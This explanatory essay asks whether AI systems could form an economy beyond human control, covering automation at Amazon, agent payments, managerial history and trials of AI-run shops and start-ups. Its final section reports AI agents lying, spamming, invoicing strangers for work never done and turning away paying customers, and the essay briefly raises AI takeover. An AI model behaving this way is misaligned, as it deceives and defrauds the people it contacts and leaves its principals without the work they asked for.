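# Whether Advanced AI Can Form an Economy Outside Human Control

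## What would make an AI economy separate from human control?

An autonomous AI economy would be one in which AI systems produce, trade and invest without people directing them. None exists today, though parts of one do, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how far those parts could combine. Some expect machines to eventually run an economy that doesn't need people, while others expect human managers, owners, customers and manual workers to remain indispensable. The disagreement is partly over the word "autonomous", which writers often use to mean just one kind of independence from people. An economy could do without human managers and still depend on human electricians, or need no human labour and still belong to shareholders.

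Software makes many of the decisions behind an ordinary order on Amazon's online store. Well before the customer buys a product, software has forecast demand for it, set the quantity to buy and picked the warehouses to hold it. Amazon makes such forecasts for more than 400 million products every day. Software also computes the delivery date on the product page and sometimes marks the price down. After the customer pays, other programs bundle the order with other people's and choose a route for the parcel, and the stock count used to plan the next round of buying goes down by one.

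Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems* begins in 2011, when Amazon was outgrowing the spreadsheets its staff used to watch inventory. Engineers first ran randomised trials over several months, in which algorithms managed some products and people managed others in the traditional way. People could overrule the algorithms but seldom did. Around 2014, someone at a high-level meeting proposed making whole product categories "100% automated", and someone else predicted that "all hell will break loose". Management went ahead, and Amazon reports that more items stayed in stock and costs fell.

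People still control much of Amazon's system. Executives set the aims, such as the 2019 promise of one-day delivery, and engineers then spent several years redesigning the system around them. Outside sellers who use Amazon's warehouses account for about 60 percent of the store's sales, and they decide what to stock and what to charge. Hundreds of employees answer sellers' questions about why the software did what it did, and a single answer can take hundreds of hours, so the people in charge of the system don't always understand it. The orders come from people who want the items, drivers deliver the parcels, and Amazon can turn the whole system off.

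### The buyer as software

The customer is the newest link in the chain to be automated. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as writing code, sending messages or making payments. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group mostly at Google DeepMind, describes an agent more mechanically, as a language model joined to a conventional program that keeps the model running and on task. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for what it does, such as the shopper who uses a shopping agent.

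In November 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it lets an agent pay without seeing the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Users would then set limits for the agent's decisions instead of approving each one.

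As of late 2026, AI agents can take a purchase from search to payment, but not yet reliably or often. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or at least a suitable suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). The same article reports that 23 percent of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Agent-placed orders are growing quickly, but from a very low base. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, puts them over the Black Friday period at 197 times the level of the previous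 year's peak season. A second year of such growth would bring agents to roughly 3 percent of orders, though growth from a base near zero rarely continues at the same rate.

### Five kinds of independence

The Amazon order runs almost without people in one respect and depends on them entirely in others. It helps to give the respects names:

- Decisions: no person chooses the goals, approves the main choices or could reverse them in time.
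- Infrastructure: no person or company can switch the system off.
- Law: no human owner or principal stands behind it.
- Matter: it needs no human labour to build, power and repair its equipment.
- Demand: it needs no human customers.

None of these brings the others with it.

High-frequency trading programs make their own decisions but have little other independence. They buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, far faster than any trader could react. Firms own them, answer for them and can shut them down. Tomašev and colleagues recount that the leading explanation of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden and severe market collapse, is that automated trading set it off. The firms involved did not have time to shut their programs down, so any definition of human direction has to include the ability to intervene "in time".

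People can control an organisation's decisions without controlling the infrastructure it runs on. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, members propose and vote on decisions through software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many separately owned computers maintain. People direct everything the organisation does, but no single company hosts the ledger or can shut it down.

The owner of an asset need not be the one who makes decisions about it. A six-year-old can inherit an estate while a guardian manages all of it, and in principle an AI system could hold assets in its own name while a person approved each payment. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a much more ambitious arrangement, in which agents would have digital identities "independent of any human operator", hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, own assets and enter binding agreements. This is a proposal, not a working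 system, and it seems to conflate practical control with legal ownership. An agent that alone holds a wallet's cryptographic key controls the wallet in practice, but that doesn't determine whether a court would recognise the agent as its owner.

In *Where is technology taking the economy?*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2017) imagines an economy in which automatic processes supply food, news, entertainment and everything else at no cost. He points out that it would have no jobs, wages or priced output, so its measured GDP would be zero, but its people would lack nothing. Such an economy would need no human labour and would exist wholly to serve human wants. The people in it might also vote on what it makes.

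Some AI researchers worry more about the opposite combination, in which human labour is necessary but not in charge, as most labour has been for most of history. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra coined the phrase "self-sufficient AI population" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence for AI systems that could go on multiplying if every human died. But she also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

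Independence of demand is the hardest to picture, but economists' accounts don't require production to end in somebody consuming something. Final demand includes goods bought for use or investment, but not inputs that firms use up in making other goods, so a company that buys machines to expand counts as a final buyer. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, similarly argued in an article from the Darden School of Business, around 2019, that although people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "the basic economic function is the same". His example was the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. People ordered, built and owned those server farms, but the goods went to the upkeep of machines.

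It's an imperfect example because the companies presumably expected human customers or advertisers to pay for it all eventually. A purer example would be a government that made its citizens spend every spare hour building computers that served nobody, or Scott Alexander's imagined loop of companies that sell only to one another.

The five conditions affect people's position in two ways. Decisions, infrastructure and law determine whether people are in command, meaning that they give the orders, can shut the machines down and legally own the assets. Matter and demand determine whether the economy needs people. If it can't do without their work or spending, they have market power, the ability to influence prices or terms instead of having to accept them. Baggage handlers, for example, have no say in an airline's scheduling software, but a strike by them can still stop its flights. The order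 in which machines gain the two kinds of independence therefore matters a good deal. People who lose command while machines still need them have something to bargain with. If machines stop needing them first, people depend entirely on keeping their ownership and their ability to shut the machines down.

### From the second economy to agent economies

*The second economy* (Arthur, 2011) described machine-run business well before language models. Its first example is airport check-in. A traveller puts a card into a kiosk and gets a boarding pass three or four seconds later. In those seconds, computers check the flight, the seat, the traveller's history and the security lists, and adjust the aircraft's weight distribution. The other example is freight through Rotterdam, where clerks with clipboards once registered each shipment and telephoned ahead. Now a portal scans the radio tags, and computers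 at the depots and destinations coordinate the routing automatically.

Arthur named this activity the second economy and called it "autonomous", meaning that people may design it but don't directly run it. This is a fairly mild form of independence in decision-making. He was clear that the second economy was not materially independent, since it made nothing tangible and people still had to do physical work such as putting luggage on the belt.

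He also very roughly estimated its size. US labour productivity had grown by 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and studies attributed 65 to 100 percent of that growth to digitisation. Arthur settled on 2.4 percent a year. With a constant workforce, output growing at that rate doubles in about 30 years, so by 2025 the second economy would be as large as the whole physical economy of 1995. The ranges he started from imply growth of about 1.6 to 3 percent a year, which would put the doubling between about 2018 and 2038.

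The estimate has a deeper problem than its spread, because it measures how much output digital technology has added rather than how much activity goes on with nobody in charge. An architect who works faster with design software adds to Arthur's total, even though the architect is still in charge of the design.

By 2017 Arthur was calling it the "autonomous economy" and had shifted his emphasis from automatic processes to intelligence. In his account, any business could now use algorithms to make judgements that workers used to make. He concluded that the main economic problem had changed from producing enough to deciding who gets a share. He noted that US household income, if divided equally, already came to about $73,000 per household, but that jobs, the usual way of getting a share, were becoming scarcer.

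So far, evidence from shopping agents doesn't support Arthur's view that concentration is little cause for worry because the components of this external intelligence "can't easily be owned" and tend to pass into the public domain. In the last full week of November 2026, agents from Meta, xAI and OpenAI placed 92 percent of the agent orders on Forter's network.

The machines Arthur described served a human economy above them. Korinek went further and thought an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" could function without humans. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, offers a way to classify some of the cases between these two. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and it sorts such economies along two dimensions.

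Agent economies can differ in origin and permeability. People may build one on purpose, or it may emerge unplanned as many firms and users adopt agents. Permeability is how much events in the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. A sealed market for testing medical or financial agents before release would be intentional and nearly impermeable, though a completely impermeable economy would be useless, according to the paper. A market built with its own currency, which agents could exchange for ordinary money under supervision, would be intentional and somewhat permeable. Some insulation might also arise unplanned if people and AI systems found it awkward to do business with each other. An agent economy that was both unplanned and fully permeable would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

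The paper predicts an unplanned and highly permeable agent economy by default, and proposes auctions and special currencies as ways to steer away from it. Such an economy can form without anyone deciding to create it, because each firm deploys agents for its own reasons. Insulation, however, depends on what everyone does, and no single actor controls it. Some retailers ban AI agents, as Steele notes, but a shop that does this alone probably loses the orders to its competitors. To change the overall permeability, many parties would have to act together, and each has a reason to wait for the others to go first.

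A year later, the shopping data look much like this prediction. Agents can check out in two ways. Some use protocols designed by OpenAI and Google, through which a store hands its checkout to the agent. These protocols are about as close as retail has come to intentional construction. Other agents, including Meta's Muse, use the store's ordinary web pages as a human shopper would, with no special arrangement. Ordinary pages accounted for only 15 percent of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of September 7, 2026, the month Meta launched Muse, and 80 percent in the week of November 23. Total agent orders rose about sixteenfold over that period, so protocol orders probably still grew several times over, but orders through ordinary pages grew far faster. These figures cover one vendor's network over one autumn, and a single new product caused much of the change, though the fact that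 one product could do so fits the argument reasonably well.

Permeability is different from human control. Of all the cases above, the sealed test market is the most separate from the human economy, yet it is also the most firmly under human control. Stock-market algorithms are closely tied to the human economy but can still act too fast for the people responsible for them to control. The definition also combines people's influence on the AI economy with its influence on them, and these could change separately. At present, people have strong influence over the AI economy; a shopper can stop a sale by declining the fingerprint check. An AI economy that needed neither human workers nor human buyers would be much harder to influence through strikes and boycotts, but it would still compete with people for electricity, land and materials, and its booms and crashes could still affect them.

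## Did human managers absorb earlier technologies?

Economic history gives one reason to expect people to stay in command of an AI economy. Steam railways, electric motors and computers each made much more money once somebody had reorganised a business around them. That took managerial skill, the ability to organise people, machines and information into profitable production. Far fewer people had this skill than could afford the machines. On this account, managers took charge of the machines that took over tasks.

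The argument claims that new technologies become properly profitable only after people reorganise work around them, and that people will always do the reorganising. Historians can check the first claim, but the second is harder to settle from the past, because people did the reorganising in every case below when nothing else was capable of it.

### Railways and the salaried manager

The historian Alfred Chandler made the best-known case for the importance of managers in *The Visible Hand* (1977). According to *Master of Business Historians*, an American Heritage essay on his work, the United States had no middle managers as late as 1840. These are salaried people who supervise other managers and report to salaried executives. By the middle of the twentieth century, companies run by salaried managers were the most powerful institutions in the American economy. The book's title plays on Adam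 Smith's invisible hand, because managers inside one company now coordinated work that separate firms had once coordinated by buying and selling.

Chandler (1995), in *The railroads*, traces the change partly to a safety problem. The first railways used horses, and their owners could let other carriers use the rails, much as turnpike companies did with coaches. Steam locomotives were far faster, and nearly all American lines had a single track, so one headquarters had to control every train. Railroads also cost far more to run than steamboats. Chandler (1965), in *The Railroads*, notes that the largest steamboat line on the western rivers had six boats and would seldom have cost more than $175,000 a year to run. In 1854 the Pennsylvania Railroad's transportation department had a payroll of $1.07 million.

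In the 1850s small railways made money while several of the biggest were in financial trouble. Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the New York and Erie, blamed the way they were managed. He wrote that the superintendent of a fifty-mile line could be out on the track constantly, and "each person is personally known to him". Nobody could run five hundred miles that way, and the Erie had about 4,000 employees spread over that distance, according to *Managing Big Business*. McCallum split the line into divisions, gave each superintendent authority over his own, and demanded regular detailed reports. In 1855 he set out the arrangement in what was probably the first modern organisation chart, and other large railways copied him.

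General Motors ran into a similar problem two generations later. In 1919 it was the fifth-largest industrial company in the United States, a loose collection of dozens of car and parts makers that its founder, William Durant, had never coordinated. They kept building plants and accumulating stock as the country entered a recession, and by November 1920 sales had fallen to a quarter of their level in early summer. The company already knew how to make cars, and Alfred Sloan, who ran one of the subsidiaries, rescued it by setting up a central office to supervise the divisions and a common system of figures.

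The railway managers' methods may be older than the railways. *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025) argues that after reforms that began in 1817, the US Army had a hierarchy of salaried career managers, with divisions, staff departments and reporting systems. Between 1824 and 1838 the army lent engineers to canal and railway projects, and the first railway to get substantial help, the Baltimore and Ohio, became a model for the rest. This would weaken the thesis only slightly, because people would still have adapted an existing skill to a new machine.

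Some railways seem to have made money without being managed well. *Imperial Origins* quotes two accounting historians, Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve, who point out that many early railways earned returns so easily that they could survive without being efficient. Hoskin and Macve think companies adopted elaborate hierarchies mainly to control their workers. McCallum conceded that a lucrative enough business could pay its shareholders under "the most loose and inefficient management". Managers could also be slow to adopt helpful tools. Railway officials resisted using the telegraph to oversee their trains until decades after the Civil War, according to Schwantes in *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*.

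### Forty years of electric power

Electricity took longer to make businesses more efficient. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but there was little evidence of a gain in efficiency by 1900, according to History News Network. The economic historian Paul David drew economists' attention to the delay in a 1990 paper. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of that paper. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

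Productivity jumped only in that last decade. For about thirty years before it, output in US manufacturing had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital going into it. From 1919 to 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few inventions in particular industries can't explain the jump.

The gains from electric motors came mostly from redesigning the factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts throughout the building, so owners built several floors around the engine and put machines where the shafts could reach them. Owners who first bought electric motors often kept this layout and used each motor to turn a section of shafting for a group of machines. In the 1920s firms began to give every machine its own motor. They could then build on a single storey,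 with lighter walls because no shafting hung from them, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Factories did have to be redesigned before firms got the full benefit of electricity, as the thesis holds, but much of the forty-year delay had nothing to do with anyone's skill. David's explanation, as he and Wright restate it, is that firms owned working steam-era factories that it didn't pay to replace. Power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because political changes let utilities escape regulation by individual towns and build regional networks. War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry rose to 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier. That made it worth paying for steadier workers and quicker ways of moving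 materials.

### Computers and the American advantage

David wrote his 1990 paper with computers in mind. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his observation that as much time had passed since the first microprocessor as had passed between the first power stations and 1900. This implied that the payoff from computers might still be coming, and in the United States it soon came. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.3 percent a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1995–2006. In Europe it fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percent, although European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices.

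Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, studied American-owned workplaces in Britain to see whether the difference came from American surroundings or American management. In their model, the effect of computers on output is α + σO, where O measures how a firm manages and α is what computers would contribute if O were zero. If σ is positive, the same computers add more to output in firms with a higher O.

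Their British data covered more than 11,000 workplaces between 1995 and 2003. Each extra 1 percent of computer capital was associated with about 0.063 percent more output per worker in workplaces owned by American multinationals, and 0.046 percent more in those owned by other foreign multinationals. The difference came from industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale. To test whether Americans had simply bought the better workplaces, the economists also followed workplaces that changed hands. Before a takeover, the workplaces that Americans would acquire got no more from their computers than the others did. Afterwards they got more, but only from the second and third years. The takeover evidence is fairly thin, with 261 observations from before the takeovers, and the difference between American and other foreign buyers is barely significant at the 10 percent level.

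To see what the Americans were doing differently, Bloom and colleagues combined data on computers and company accounts with a survey of management at 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers asked managers open questions about hiring, promotion, rewards and handling poor performers, without telling them their answers were being scored. Firms with high scores got more out of their computers. After adjusting for this, the economists found that the American advantage shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They calculated, very roughly, that their results could account for half of the gap between American and European productivity growth.

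The surveys also covered shop-floor operations, targets and monitoring, but only people management was clearly connected with the returns to computers. This makes sense if the difficulty with computers was moving staff into new roles, but it limits how far the study applies to AI. A firm without human staff would have nobody to promote or fire, and might not need the skill in managing people that these firms had.

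Surveys can't rule out that successful firms manage well because they have the time and money to do so. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem with an experiment that gave free consulting to large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at randomly chosen plants introducing routines such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of stock. Productivity at the chosen plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, with much the same looms and workers. Only 17 firms took part, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the experiment is the most direct evidence that management raises output.

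The Indian firms could have adopted these routines years earlier, but many owners hadn't heard of them or doubted that they would be profitable. Well-run competitors didn't drive the badly run ones out of business, partly because owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with a plant, so a firm's size depended heavily on how many male relatives were available to manage it.

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains. A firm adopting a new technology spends heavily on training, redesigning jobs and rewriting procedures. National accounts count the hours that go into this work but mostly miss the asset it creates, so measured productivity is at first too low. Years later, the asset helps to produce goods that the accounts do count, and measured productivity is too high. Plotted over time,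 the error dips and then climbs, like a J. For computer hardware and software, the paper estimates that the true level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official one. Flat early productivity figures are therefore a poor reason to dismiss AI, but they don't show that a boom is coming, because a technology that never raised productivity would produce them too.

In all these cases, "human control" meant control by only some people. Mill owners in early nineteenth-century England absorbed the power loom, which could do the work of 10 to 20 people weaving by hand at home. Cotton handloom weavers' average earnings fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. Factory workers' real wages hardly grew between 1806 and 1835.

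### How far one manager can reach

McCallum's railway and the Mumbai mills were both limited by how much one competent and trusted person could oversee. Robert Lucas built a theory of the firm, usually known as the span-of-control model, on this limit in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978).

Leave machinery aside and suppose that a manager with talent *x* hires *n* workers. Output is

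*y* = *x* · *n*^θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

Talent multiplies whatever the group produces, so a good manager is worth more at the head of a large firm than a small one. The exponent θ is below 1 because the manager's attention gets thinner as the firm grows, and each new worker adds less than the last. The manager goes on hiring until the next worker would add no more than the wage *w*, which happens at

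*n* = (θ*x*/*w*)^(1/(1−θ)).

If θ is 0.8, the outer exponent is 5, and a manager twice as talented as another runs a firm with 32 times as many workers. But even the best manager's firm has a finite size, because at some point the next worker would produce more under somebody else. People choose whichever job pays them more, so those above a certain level of talent become managers and the rest work for them. The result is many firms of very unequal size, each as large as its manager can handle. In this example, the managers keep a fifth of output as the return on a talent that nobody can duplicate.

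Now suppose that somebody can. A firm runs *m* copies of one AI manager, each costing *c* in computing, and divides its workers evenly among them. Each copy oversees *n*/*m* workers, and the firm produces

*m* · *x* · (*n*/*m*)^θ = *x* · *m*^(1−θ) · *n*^θ.

Doubling both managers and workers now doubles output, so the limit on the firm's size is gone. Managers less talented than the AI can't compete unless they cost less than a copy. With θ still at 0.8, the cheapest mix is one copy for every four workers when a copy costs as much as a worker. When a copy costs a hundredth as much, the cheapest mix is 25 copies for every worker, and output per worker is about two and a half times higher than in the first case.

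That gain is large but limited, even with unlimited managers, because the people doing the work are now the scarce input. In a competitive market, they would still receive 80 percent of output in this example, and their wages would rise. They would no longer control the firm but would keep considerable market power. But if AI systems and robots can replace the workers too, the firm can expand by buying more of both, and people's only remaining connection with production is what they own or buy.

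The algebra also assumes that the copies run separate teams that never get in one another's way, like a chain of identical shops. McCallum could not assume this, because trains on a single track do get in one another's way. The old limit returns in a new form if the copies have to spend their time reporting to one another.

### A firm with no people in it

The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI will remove this limit too. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) excerpts his essay on a fully automated company, in which all the workers and managers are AI systems. Patel says that people imagine a very clever assistant for everyone and overlook the collective advantages of software, which can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". (Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller, model on its outputs.) For example,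 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow what every employee and product is doing, but Patel argues that an AI version of him could, given enough chips. Its copies could look into thousands of questions at once and pool what they learned, without the misunderstanding and office politics that interfere when people pass information up a hierarchy.

Patel also expects such firms to evolve. A successful human company can't reproduce itself, because much of what makes it work is in its employees' heads and habits. The takeover evidence supports this, since American owners needed two or three years to get more out of the computers in a workplace they bought. An automated firm could copy its whole management into a new branch in an afternoon, and its owners could keep whichever versions did best.

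He is probably too quick to treat coordination as solved. Computing costs money, and a firm that splits a fixed budget between two copies halves the thinking each can do. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. But both problems can shrink, and neither means that managers have to be human.

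Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the much slower process in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Laboratories can speed up invention without doing much to speed up adoption, as happened with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to shift towards controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do, monitoring it and limiting its access. They don't think people need to be cleverer than a system to control it, and they expect companies to have commercial reasons not to deploy systems they can't control.

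The slow payoff from electric motors and computers fits the account of adoption given by Patel's critics. But their disagreement with him is less about how fast existing companies change than about whether adoption depends on those companies changing. Bloom and colleagues point to studies of deregulation and freer trade in which much of the productivity growth came from new firms and plants displacing old ones. If that happens with AI, an automated start-up would not have to wait for an old company to retrain its managers. It would still need customers, suppliers and a legal owner. Arranging these takes longer than copying software, and a large part of the disagreement between Patel and his critics is about how much longer.

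Studies published in 2025 suggest that firms' gains from AI depend on management, though not always. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and colleagues, 2025) used US census data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first, and those that had adopted early grew faster later, which is the J-curve again. The early losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured management practices, the same sort of routines that the consultants had introduced in Mumbai. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who got an AI assistant that suggested replies. They resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, without any great reorganisation of the company. A tool that helps workers do their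 existing jobs may need far less management than one that changes how a factory runs. People ran the businesses in both studies, so neither can show how much an AI system could do in their place.

The historical record has the same gap. It supports the claim about profit reasonably well, with exceptions such as the railways that made money in spite of their managers, but it provides much less evidence about control, because a locomotive or an electric motor couldn't have done McCallum's job. Three cases in which the only available managers were human can't show that managers have to be human. Anton Korinek, quoted by Knowable Magazine, makes the same distinction about work in general. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, but an AI with human-level abilities could do "any cognitive task", which would include most of managing.

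Even the older cases include some automation of management. Bloom and colleagues describe how, in the 1980s, computers let regional managers at American banks monitor branches from a distance, after which the banks needed far fewer managers in the branches. Amazon now uses software to decide how much stock to buy, which its staff used to do with spreadsheets. In both cases, more senior people kept their own jobs and chose to automate the ones below them.

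That could continue for some time. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history rather than a forecast, has the first companies without human workers appearing in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Over the next few years, many firms automate their management but keep a human board of directors and human employees for tasks that suit them. Cheap general-purpose robots arrive only in the late 2030s. This order of events is plausible because software is easier to copy than robots are to build. The directors of such a company would formally have the final say, but they could use it only if they could follow what the automated managers were doing and stop it in time. The firms whose trading programs took part in the 2010 flash crash could not do this.

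## Can AI systems run a business without human direction?

Since 2025 a few companies have put AI systems in charge of small businesses and published the results. Most of the businesses lost money. The AI managers handled suppliers, stock and prices reasonably well when they already had customers, but they were bad at finding them. People also did more of the work and made more of the decisions than the phrase "AI-run shop" suggests.

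### Vending machines

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the lunchroom of the AI company's San Francisco office. The first shopkeeper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, under the name Claudius. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's note on the trial, also titled *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office messaging system. The first phase lasted a month, according to Futurism's Al-Sibai. Staff from Andon Labs, the AI testing company that set up the shop with Anthropic, restocked it.

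Claudius, an AI agent that Anthropic used to run a small shop in its office, quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

None of Andon Labs' other vending agents had made a meaningful profit either, even though staff regularly stepped in, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered credits at its happy-hour price, which amounted to a loan on very bad terms.

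Project Vend's second phase went much better. Anthropic switched to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent software to keep track of its customers, and put more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But its staff kept changing the setup, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from people reorganising the business around them. Customers could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors, according to The Decoder. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked another of Andon Labs' machines into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

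A simulation is easier to repeat than a real shop. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day to keep it in place. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute different goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

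In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score has been rising by about $822 for every month between model releases, but it is still well below the $63,000 or so that the designers estimate a good strategy would make in the year. The best models have mostly stopped losing track of the task. They keep working at a steady rate for the whole simulated year, and they get good prices by haggling or by finding a cheaper supplier.

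The simulation makes it easier to turn a profit in two ways. The score leaves out the cost of running the model, and the program supplies the customers. Sales depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week, so a model that stocks the machine with sensible products at sensible prices will sell some. A shop in an office lunchroom similarly has customers close at hand.

### A boutique and a café

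In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude models, chose the products, set the prices, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the shop's chief executive. The staff greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

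Luna mixed up the employees' schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The news site SFGATE visited in September and found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

In August an employee lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI store manager, had forgotten the policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The headlines about an AI firing a worker were therefore only partly right, because Luna did what a shift supervisor might do and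 people made the final decision.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company signed the lease, then gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. Fortune (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' shops and cafés, a lead agent oversees sub-agents for buying, customer messages and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, sifted the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

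The boom had ended by November, when the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, running Mona cost as much as the café's revenue or more, which left nothing for the rent, the coffee or the barista. The large gains in the previous section's span-of-control calculation depend on AI managers costing very little compared with the workers. Mona's cost might be small relative to the revenue of a chain of busy cafés, but it is high for a single café with so few sales.

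### Businesses from scratch

Bottleneck Labs, which tests AI agents, let GPT-5.6 Sol take over an iPhone app with 61 users. According to its report, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent was told to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours, with $350, an email account and a computer with full administrator rights. It made several legitimate changes to the app's code, then spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Along the way it lied and sent spam. It gained five users and earned nothing. The total loss was $447, but the agent's cash fell by only about $100, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of computing.

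In September 2026 the company repeated the test with seven models. Each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and together they again earned nothing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it invoiced strangers for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Almost all the agents chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. The agents spent about $360 on real transactions and $2,800 on computing.

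A more careful trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on November 30. Three of the newest models came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and email, and could create sub-agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out the worst behaviour of the September trial. The businesses also had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something customers couldn't get from a chatbot.

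After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money, a combined $2,742 before computing costs. They had made 12 sales worth $826. Fable made 11 of those sales but advertised so heavily that it lost an average of $203 per business. Its site for same-day funeral programmes brought in $338 but lost $503, the largest loss of any business. Gemini made one sale and lost an average of $256 per business. Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent so little, though a model that spent nothing would have ranked higher. Astra also read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

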